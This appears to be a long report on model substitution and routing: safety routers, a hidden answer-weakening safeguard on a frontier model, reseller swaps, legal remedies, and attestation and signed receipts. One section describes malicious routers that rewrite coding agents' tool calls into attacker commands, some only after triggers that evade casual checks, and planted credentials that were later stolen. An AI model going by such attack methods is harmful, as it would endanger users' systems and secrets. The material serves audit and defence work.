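| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5, deliberately weakened for some AI research | Safety | Borderline |
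| Claude Sonnet 4, August and September 2025 | Sonnet 4, on the wrong type of server | Fault | No, but Anthropic disclosed it late |
| Composer 2 in Cursor, March 2026 | Composer 2, which Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5 | Oversight | No, but Cursor left out the base model |

### ChatGPT's safety router

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded access to the older GPT-4o, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. The following month, customers who had selected GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages.

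*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au, gives a timeline. On 2 September, OpenAI published a post that mentioned a routing system for "acute distress". On 27 September, an investigation posted on X showed that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing the next day.

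Turley said in the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that ChatGPT may switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, and that it chooses the model separately for each message. The Decoder pointed out that such topics go well beyond acute distress. Customers could not turn the routing off, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

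Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This discloses little, because the model can change without the user noticing, as heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* warned, and people who haven't noticed a change won't ask. Even asking might not reveal the switch, because "Which model are you?" is a new message on a harmless subject. The router might send it to GPT-4o, which could truthfully give its own name.

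A customer who chose GPT-4o and unknowingly got GPT-5 received a substitute, even if GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had disclosed the routing in advance, but it turned out to cover more conversations than OpenAI had said.

There is some evidence that newer models handle these conversations better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to the default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. That supports routing people in distress to the updated model, but it doesn't measure how often the router switched models unnecessarily, which was the main complaint. Many experts and users welcomed the routing, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the routing.

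### Codex and cyber risk

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. The same day, OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that automated monitors would look for signs of suspicious activity. It warned that the monitors could affect legitimate developers and offered them a way to verify their identity.

A week later, a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex all day noticed that it had suddenly slowed down and felt different. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had advertised the model as 25% faster, so a slowdown was a reasonable sign of a switch. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the reply's model field, and posted the result in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on Hacker News.

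OpenAI's server reported the switch correctly, but Codex did not show it to the customer. The log is good evidence because OpenAI, unlike a reseller hiding a swap, had no obvious reason to report a false model name.

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a company notice saying that rerouted customers could verify their identity to regain access and that OpenAI planned to add notifications. The notifications had arrived by the end of April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that reroutes a request to GPT-5.2 when it detects a high-risk signal, and shows the customer a notice. In the weeks in between, the rerouting was undisclosed substitution, because OpenAI had told developers in general to expect some interference but did not tell affected customers when it happened.

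It is unknown how often the monitors were wrong. Forum users complained of false alarms, and a follow-up comment in the Hacker News thread suggests that the switching returned even after verification, but neither shows how often this happened. In June 2026, OpenAI withdrew both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as users discuss in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. OpenAI now has separate safeguards for API customers and may limit access when it detects enough suspicious traffic.

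### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new safety filters. Requests about cybersecurity or biology could visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier AI models, but less well, and the customer would not know.

Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic publishes with each major model. Anthropic listed three ways of weakening the answers:

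- modifying the customer's prompt
- adding "steering vectors", which are numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of new or existing weights and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, although its *System Card* (2026) says the company is uncertain how severe those risks are. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not helping competitors, so the two motives are hard to separate.

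Anthropic had specifically ruled out a fallback to another model for these requests, so Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* is wrong to describe Fable 5 as quietly rerouting them to a lesser model. Whether the safeguard was substitution depends on the method. Editing the prompt or steering the activations leaves the weights unchanged, but fine-tuning changes them, so the customer would get a different version of the model under the same name. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but in a 319-page document, and did not tell customers which of their answers it had weakened.

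Customers would have struggled to detect this from the replies. At a rate of 0.03%, the formula given earlier for catching partial substitution requires about 10,000 requests, even if every weakened reply were recognizable (ln(20) / 0.0003 ≈ 10,000). But the usual audit questions would never reveal it, because a request for random digits or a boiling point would not set off the filter. Similarly, an auditor of ChatGPT or Codex who never writes about distress or computer exploits will see only the selected model.

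The system card angered many researchers, and Anthropic backed down within two days. It told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 in the apps, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also rewrote the relevant part of the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

### Should a safety switch ever be silent?

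When Anthropic withdrew the safeguard, it explained why it had kept it hidden. If a filter is visible, an attacker can see which wordings trigger a notice and keep rewording the request until none appears. The developer then has to make the filter more robust, which takes time and tends to catch more innocent requests. Attackers learn less from a hidden filter, so the developer can aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner.

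Anthropic's later experience partly supports this argument. Its visible filters are broad, and it warns Fable 5 customers to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity tasks. In August 2026, it defended a similar drawback in biology, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. But Anthropic also lists frontier AI development among the areas where its false-alarm rates were lowest as of September, so it seems to have made a visible filter for these requests fairly precise in about three months.

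The main argument against switching models silently is that filters make mistakes, and customers can't respond to mistakes they can't see. A visible switch lets the customer rephrase the request, complain or go to another company. An engineer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. The developer also gets no reports of false alarms that customers don't know about. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The policy also gave customers a reason to doubt any poor answer from Fable 5, including the vast majority that the safeguard never touched.

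Companies may not be able to hide a switch to another model for long. A Codex customer found one by reading a log a week after the model's release. Weakening the same model is harder to spot, but a determined attacker could still compare its answers with those of another developer's model.

The probing argument is weaker for ChatGPT's router, because someone who rewords a sad message to keep talking to GPT-4o is far less dangerous than someone trying to build a weapon. A better reason for not telling users might be that a notice could feel like a rebuke to a person in distress, but Turley did not mention this in the statement.

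The case for telling customers about a switch is stronger than the case against, at least when they have paid for a named model. Telling them means the developer has to accept a broader filter and some delay, but customers then know which answers to distrust.

### What a disclosed fallback looks like

Anthropic's apps now show a notice when a filter switches a conversation to another model, and label the reply with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 or 5.1 go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on that model until the customer switches back. If the customer has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

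The filter also reads files, search results and the app's memory, so text that the customer never typed can cause a switch. After a switch from Fable 5 to Opus, Anthropic charges Opus rates for the new answer. It also bills for some blocked requests, which it says is to disrupt attacks on its filters.

The cheaper Opus 5 and 5.5 have similar notices. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that all fallbacks are visible to the customer. The filter blocks some requests without a fallback, such as attempts to extract the private reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5.

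In the API, by contrast, a flagged request returns a refusal with a category, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Developers can then retry the request on another model or choose to have Anthropic's server do so automatically. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) show in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the reply then contains a special block at each switch and gives a token count for each model.

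When a third-party app uses the API, Anthropic tells the app's owner about the switch, but the owner decides whether to tell users. For example, a translation service could advertise Fable 5, turn on automatic fallback, and never tell users when Opus answers instead.

### Misrouted Claude requests

In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong group of servers. Anthropic has separate groups for requests with short and long contexts. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025).

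About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted, according to a Chinese translation of Anthropic's postmortem (2026). A small error rate can affect that many people. If 1% of messages are misrouted at random, a customer who sends 36 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup> ≈ 0.30).

Once Anthropic had sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send any follow-up messages there too. Some customers would therefore have had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

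Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms that resell Claude than on Anthropic's own API. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted on Google's Vertex AI. Anyone who compared Bedrock with Anthropic's API at the end of August could have found a real difference and wrongly blamed Amazon for it.

The routing error began on 5 August and grew worse from 29 August, according to the status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Bedrock until 18 September. The routing error overlapped with the token error described earlier and with a compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

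In the full account, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that, but the uneven pattern fits a fault better than a policy of cutting costs. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests a different model answered, so this was not substitution. The disclosure was late, however, and Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

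### Composer 2 and its hidden base

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described it as an attempt to keep pace with larger companies. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* notes that Cursor named no outside base model in its launch materials.

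By the next day, there were reports that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed them in a friendly statement (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot said Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 further and accessed it through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted it was "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

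Customers who selected Composer 2 got Composer 2, so this was not substitution. Cursor had also changed the base model considerably. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, its predecessor 44.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 58.2.

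The omission could still matter to customers. For example, a company that bans its staff from using Chinese models might have approved Composer 2 by mistake. A fingerprint test would not reliably have revealed Composer 2's origin, because LLMmap seldom traced altered models to the models they were built from. Cursor has since published its training recipe, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says plainly that Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi's open weights.

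### Complaints that nobody has measured

Many other accusations depend on how a model identifies itself. In the Cursor forum thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, a user alleged that the tool was sending requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to older models. Cursor replied that it never swaps a chosen model and that Claude models identify themselves unreliably. The evidence on self-identification supports the claim about unreliability, but it can't prove that Cursor never swaps models.

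Google's developer forum has a similar exchange about Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, the official reply denies any "model swapping" and attributes models' confusion about their identity to long system prompts. The customer also had more specific evidence, an account setting that read "hasAnthropicModelAccess: false", and complained that an earlier reply had ignored it. Only Google could say whether the setting has an innocent explanation.

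Complaints about the AI search company Perplexity are also hard to judge. A customer of the Indian phone company Airtel claimed that the offer of a free Perplexity Pro subscription with its phone plans was misleading. A Perplexity spokesperson called it "absolutely false" that Airtel customers got a different version, according to The Free Press Journal's *Airtel User Alleges Free Perplexity Pro Offer Is Misleading*. In August 2026, another user complained that Perplexity's web app no longer showed which model had written an answer, as quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026). If that is true, customers lost the simplest way to notice a switch.

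Quality can also decline for ordinary reasons. When Codex users complained in 2025 that the tool was getting worse, OpenAI's Codex team investigated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and some gradual changes in behaviour, partly encouraged by new features, but no single large problem.

Coding tools may also use models the user didn't select, because the selected model can hand parts of a job to subagents that run on other models. A Claude user quoted in The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026) chose Opus 4.6 and complained that it passed subtasks to Opus 5, which used up the account's limits faster. *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?* reports that a Codex user who had selected GPT-5.5 found GPT-5.4 Mini in their usage records, which delegation might also explain.

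The helper was newer than the selected model in the Claude case and apparently cheaper in the Codex case, so saving money can't be the whole explanation. Customers can discover the delegation afterwards if they check usage records that list every model. The delegation is disclosed routing if the tool notifies customers beforehand that it may use other models. Otherwise, a customer who selected one model for the whole job has a fair complaint.

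## What do customers lose, and what recourse do they have?

Customers can overpay and get worse answers. Researchers have measured both at some resellers, though usually without establishing that a model swap was the cause. Other harms, such as wasted engineering time and damage to the named developer's reputation, are plausible but unmeasured. A deceived customer has several possible legal claims, but no court or regulator in the US, the EU or China appears to have ruled on a swap of one language model for another.

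### Buyers

A buyer who pays for model A and gets the cheaper model B overpays by the difference in price. At the invented prices used earlier, a customer who buys 20 million tokens a month at $10.50 per million pays $210. If the reseller answers 10% of the requests with a model that costs $0.50 per million, the customer pays $21 for output worth about $1. The customer might not notice the $20 loss, but a reseller with 1,000 such customers would make an extra $19,000 a month.

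Nobody has measured this kind of overpayment directly, because that would require knowing which replies came from model B. Overpayment for extra tokens is easier to measure. Wu and colleagues found five resellers that reported thousands more input tokens than the official API. They also checked account balances at the six services that showed them. The charges matched the reported usage to the cent, and at one service they included the surplus tokens. If the price were $5 per million input tokens, a thousand requests of 36 tokens each should cost 18 cents, but they would cost about $22 if the reseller reported 4,417 tokens for each. Customers can lose this money even if the seller never swaps the model.

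Wrong answers can do more harm than the loss of money spent on tokens. In the medical test where Gemini-2.5-flash did so badly through resellers, one question concerned a patient in active labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The right answer was to treat the patient and arrange the transfer after a written request. Zhang and colleagues report that the official endpoint chose this answer in all three runs, while all three resellers' versions chose the same wrong answer every time. This was an exam question, and the resellers may well have been running the real Gemini badly, but the result shows what could happen to someone using a medical app whose owner buys from such a reseller. That person has no contract with the reseller and probably doesn't know it exists.

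### Developers who build on the model

Programmers write their prompts and tests around the behavior of one model. Suppose the genuine model fails at some task 2% of the time and the substitute fails 40% of the time. If the seller swaps 10% of requests, the overall failure rate rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. When the programmer reruns a failed request, it succeeds about 94% of the time, so the failure looks like a random glitch. The programmer may then rewrite the prompt or search the rest of the program for a bug that isn't there. Automatic retries would hide the problem, but the programmer pays the same seller for the extra tokens.

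Substitution can also make a good change look bad. Suppose the programmer writes a better prompt that cuts the genuine model's failures from 2% to 1% but doesn't reduce the substitute's failures. If the programmer tested the old prompt on a day with no swaps and tests the new one on a day when 10% of requests are swapped, the new prompt fails 4.9% of the time and appears more than twice as bad as the old one. Tests run before launch are also unreliable if the seller gives new accounts the genuine model and starts swapping later.

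All of this is inferred from how people build software. No study has measured how much time developers lose to substituted models, and a developer who never discovers the swap couldn't report the loss.

### Researchers and safety evaluators

A researcher who tests a model through a reseller may publish a result about some other model, or about the right model running badly. On the medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through one of the audited resellers. DeepSeek-Chat scored about 73% through its official endpoint, so a paper that compared the two using the reseller's Gemini would have wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher.

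Other researchers may then build on the result. Zhang and colleagues report that papers using the most popular of the 17 services have more than 5,900 citations in total. An error could therefore spread widely, though the citation count doesn't measure how many results are wrong. Checking an old result is difficult because the service may have closed or changed suppliers. Zhang and colleagues notified authors who had used these services and received only partial acknowledgment. They don't consider using a reseller misconduct in itself, since many researchers have no official access, but they want researchers to disclose in their papers which endpoint they used.

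Safety evaluators may approve a model based on tests of a different one. Using the FlipAttack scores given earlier, a company that refuses to deploy any model scoring above 0.80 for harmfulness would have approved Gemini based on a reseller's 0.67. If it then deployed the official version, it would have released a model that scored 0.90. A company might also test the official endpoint and then buy its production traffic from a cheaper seller, giving its users a model the company never tested.

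Researchers have measured the gap in scores, but there is no documented case of an organisation approving the wrong model because of it.

### The developer whose name is on the reply

If a reseller answers with model B under model A's name, customers will blame model A for the errors. They may post complaints about it or switch to a competitor. A's developer can't easily defend itself, because the request never reached its servers and so it has no log of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues say that substitution damages developers' reputations, but they don't measure the damage.

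The developer may also lose sales. In the example above, the substitute replaces 2 billion of the genuine model's tokens a month across the reseller's 1,000 customers. At $10 per million tokens, the developer loses $20,000 a month if the reseller would otherwise have bought them.

### A seller that can swap the model can also read the prompt

A relay that can swap the model can also read every prompt and reply. The customer's connection to the relay is encrypted, and so is the relay's connection to the next company, but the relay decrypts each message in between. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the relay can also read everything that passes to and from the model's tools.

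This is especially risky for coding agents, which let a model run commands on the user's computer. If a tool call installs software, a router can replace the software's address with an attacker's, and the altered command still looks valid.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and executed every tool call it returned while watching for suspicious network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package. They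 also planted Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and an Ethereum wallet key, and watched for anyone using them.

| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Router inserted malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Router did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

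Malicious insertion occurred in 2% of free routers and in one of 28 paid routers. The paid-router result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, so the study can't show whether paying makes a customer safer.

The two routers with triggers would have passed a casual check. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests. The other acted only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking the user.

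Traffic can also reach a stranger's server by accident. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people's services began routing requests through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A customer chooses only the first router and can't see the rest of the path, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, so the users had no way to notice.

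Wu and colleagues had less worrying results, confirming no malicious insertions in the 3,332 replies that their 20 resellers gave to ordinary coding and setup requests. Four resellers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues mostly sampled free services from Chinese-language communities, while Wu and colleagues sampled English-language sellers that accept cards.

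### The canary test

Dragos's test for stolen prompts was much larger. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether attackers can break into a system, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the team sent the prompts between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and planted credentials, some of which were keys to empty AWS accounts. These links and credentials are called canaries, and any use of one reveals which prompt somebody has read.

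The canaries led the team to attackers inside three hosting companies, none of which knew about the breach until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Dragos says they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the same systems handled both.

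Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Resellers in one marketplace could turn on logging and keep the traffic that passed through them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings meant to stop a host from keeping the text. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened them automatically. It has disabled the mechanism on the paths it has confirmed, and says it found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

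OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company disconnected three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. Miller, relying on a post on X, says the three hosts were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter also says it is checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties. This might reveal hosts that don't run the advertised model themselves, which would help anyone investigating substitution.

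Liu and colleagues' study and the canary test both examined what happened to the customer's data and commands, not which model answered, so neither shows model substitution. The incentives also differ. Someone who steals secrets has a good reason to serve the genuine model, because satisfied customers keep sending more secrets, while a seller who swaps models to save money has no need to read the prompts.

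### Contracts and resale bans

A seller that advertises and charges for model A but secretly supplies model B would ordinarily be in breach of contract. The customer could then claim a refund or the difference in value. But the terms of service may allow the seller to change models or fall back to another one when the first is busy. Wu and colleagues note that a difference from the official endpoint in their results doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the seller may have disclosed a fallback or an added prompt. Terms also commonly limit the seller's liability to the fees paid, so a programmer who lost a week of work because of a swap would recover only the price of the tokens.

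Zhang and colleagues found that unofficial resellers often publish no terms. The price list may be the only written promise, and the seller can edit it at any time.

Developers' terms are little help to these customers. Zhang and colleagues report that official terms prohibit reselling API keys, and that OpenAI may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries. These rules give the developer a claim against the reseller, but they give nothing to the customer, who has no contract with the developer for that access. A customer in an unsupported country who complained to OpenAI about a fake GPT-5 would be admitting that they tried to use a service OpenAI doesn't allow there. If the developer responds by closing the reseller's accounts, the customer may be left with prepaid credit and no model.

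### Laws against deceptive selling

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, but it doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive. A false model name seems to meet this standard easily, since the model is the main thing the customer is choosing. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer who wants to sue must rely on contract law or a state consumer law.

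The FTC has acted against false claims about AI products. In 2025, it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. That case concerned a product's accuracy, but the same reasoning would apply to a seller that lied about which model it was running.

EU law is more favourable to customers, at least on paper. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. Under the Digital Content Directive, a consumer whose digital service doesn't match the contract can demand a correction and, failing that, a lower price or an end to the contract. If the seller supplies the service over a period and the fault appears during that period, the seller has to prove that the service was as promised. This would be a big advantage in cases of model substitution,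 because only the seller has the server logs. These rules only protect people who buy for private purposes, so they could help someone with a personal chatbot subscription but not a company buying API access. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to name the model.

China's consumer protection law has the largest payout relative to the price. A defrauded consumer can claim three times the price on top of the loss, with a minimum of 500 yuan. For the 425-yuan package of Claude credit described earlier, that would be an extra 1,275 yuan. The customer must show fraud, not just bad service, and the law covers purchases for everyday personal needs, so a business would probably not qualify. Article 11 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services restricts how providers keep and share users' records, which is relevant to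 relays that log prompts but not to model substitution.

### Why a claim would be hard to win

A customer who suspects substitution has to prove what happened on someone else's computer. Text-based tests only show that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. Fang and colleagues used one such test, KBF, to audit 28 endpoints on six real platforms, and reported that seven were statistically inconsistent with their references. They did not accuse the sellers of substitution, partly because a false accusation would harm an honest seller.

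A civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but flagging a seller may not meet that standard. In the earlier example of 1,000 sellers, about 61% of the flagged ones were substituting, but that figure depends on the assumption that one seller in ten substitutes, and nobody knows the real share. The seller could also blame a hidden prompt, a software fault or an unusual setting, and the audits of resellers show that such explanations are often credible.

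The evidence can also disappear. Some endpoints that Wu and colleagues flagged in their first round passed two weeks later, and a seller who receives a complaint can switch back to the genuine model the same day. A customer who suspects a swap should save the advertisement, the full replies and the reported token counts before complaining, and send the same questions to the official endpoint at the same time. Extra tokens are easier to prove than a different model, because the customer can compare the two token counts for an identical request.

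When there are many intermediaries, the customer may not be able to tell who swapped the model. This matters more for a fraud claim than for an ordinary contract claim. A reseller that promised a particular model is usually responsible for delivering it, whoever made the swap, but a reseller deceived by its own supplier could answer a fraud claim by saying that it didn't know.

To sue, a customer also has to know who the seller is. Most of the resellers used in the 187 papers are individuals who don't disclose their identities, and Zhang and colleagues note that such sellers typically take payment through personal Alipay or WeChat accounts. A large host, router or app company is easy to identify, but it controls the records that would show whether it substituted the model. In the US, a lawsuit could force it to hand over its logs, but the customer would first need enough evidence to persuade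 a judge to let the case proceed.

Most individual losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. If a customer spends $200 a month and 10% of their requests go to a model worth one-twentieth of the price, they lose $228 a year, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. Customers could combine their claims, but they would first have to discover that they shared the problem. For someone who paid by card, the most practical remedy is probably to ask the bank to reverse the payment on the grounds that the service was not as described.

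## What evidence can a provider supply short of a full proof?

A provider can sign a statement naming the model, run the model on hardware that reports what it has loaded, or record traces of the computation for someone else to check. All three take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the customer still has to trust someone, possibly the provider itself.

### Signed receipts

*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes attaching a digital signature, called a seal, to every reply from a model. The provider signs each reply with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The proposal is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the body that sets many internet standards. It has a single author and no standing as a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

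The provider makes a seal by adding its own name, the model's name and the time to the exact text of the reply, then signing the result. The customer's software then looks up the provider in a public register, which lists its public keys, models and web addresses. The software rejects the seal if the signature doesn't match, if the seal was over an hour old on arrival, or if the model or the address isn't listed for that provider. A provider can also promise to seal every reply. A missing seal then counts as a failure, so a relay can't avoid the check by deleting the seal.

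None of this shows which model ran. A provider can answer with model B and sign the reply as "model A", and the seal will pass every check. Flores acknowledges this, but argues that the seal is useful because the provider can't disown a false claim. Suppose a former employee leaks logs showing that a host served model B throughout May. A customer with sealed replies from May could prove that the host had called it model A. Without a signature, the host could blame a relay for the false name.

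The draft has some gaps. The seal doesn't cover the prompt, so a relay could answer one question with a reply the provider had sealed for another less than an hour earlier. Retiring a key also invalidates every seal made with it. A provider facing a complaint could retire its key, so a customer who wants to use a seal as evidence should also keep a copy of the signed register. These problems are hypothetical for now, because in August 2026 Flores knew of no provider that signed its replies, and nobody was running a register.

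### Hardware that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change what runs inside. When the environment starts, the processor computes a hash of the software, which is a short value that changes if any part of the software changes. The processor then signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

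The Canadian AI company Cohere added this to its Model Vault service in September 2026, as reported by Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes what the customer's software does on machines with AMD processors before it sends a prompt:

1. It sends the machine a random number, which the attestation must include. This stops anyone from replaying an old attestation.
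2. It checks that the signatures trace back to AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU.
3. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values that Cohere has published.
4. It checks that the attestation covers the encryption key on offer, so that only the measured machine can decrypt the prompt.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt and sends it.

Cohere's app also shows a green shield beside each protected model. Cohere warns customers not to treat the shield as proof, because nothing ties it to the connection that carried their request.

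The protection slows a busy server only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on one GPU with and without it. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it fell by 15%.

### Getting the weights into the measurement

An attestation describes what the machine loaded at startup, but the server reads the weights from disk later. A host could attest to the right software and then load the wrong model. Tinfoil, a company that sells attested inference, explains its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026).

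Tinfoil divides a model's weight file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128 and repeats this until a single "root hash" remains. For 140 gigabytes of weights, this takes about 34 million blocks and four rounds of grouping. Changing any bit of the weights changes the root hash, so the root hash serves as a commitment to the model.

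The root hash is one of the startup settings that the processor measures, so the attestation covers it. When the server reads the weights, the operating system checks each block against the root hash and rejects any that don't match. The hashes add about 0.8% to the file size, because each 4,096-byte block of weights needs a 32-byte hash. Loading takes about 80% longer on a fast disk, but the model normally loads only once and then runs at full speed.

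Anyone can download an open-weight model, compute its root hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. With a closed model, outsiders can only check whether the attested root hash has stayed the same. That would expose a developer who quietly changed the weights, but it wouldn't show that the original weights were the advertised ones.

Tinfoil said it knew of no other host that gave this guarantee. Cohere's guide lists the firmware, operating system, containers and GPU firmware among the measured components, but does not list the model weights separately. Unless the weights are part of an approved image, a customer can't tell from those checks which model is running.

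The operating system checks the weights only as the server reads them from disk. If the measured software also lets an operator send new weights over the network, the operator could replace the model without changing the attestation. SGLang, a popular program for serving models, has such a function. Miller reports that the host NEAR AI had left SGLang's administrative functions without a password, and that in November 2026 an attacker reached one and ran malicious code inside the protected environment. There is no sign that the attacker swapped the model. The attestation would have correctly described the software despite this vulnerability.

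Customers therefore also depend on careful review of the code. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that NEAR AI and its rival Phala rely on. Volunteers do much of the reviewing, and four of their reviews missed a flaw in how the reseller Venice encrypts replies.

### When a reseller sits in between

If the customer's own software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt to the measured machine's key, only that machine can decrypt the prompt. A reseller can pass it on but can't read it or get a cheaper model on another machine to answer it. If the reseller's server checks the attestation instead, the customer has to trust the reseller that the attestation belongs to the machine that answered.

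The encryption also has to cover every part of the request that security depends on. In Venice's system, the key for encrypting the reply travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it each time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the replies, and might have been able to replace them too unless the protected machine also signed them.

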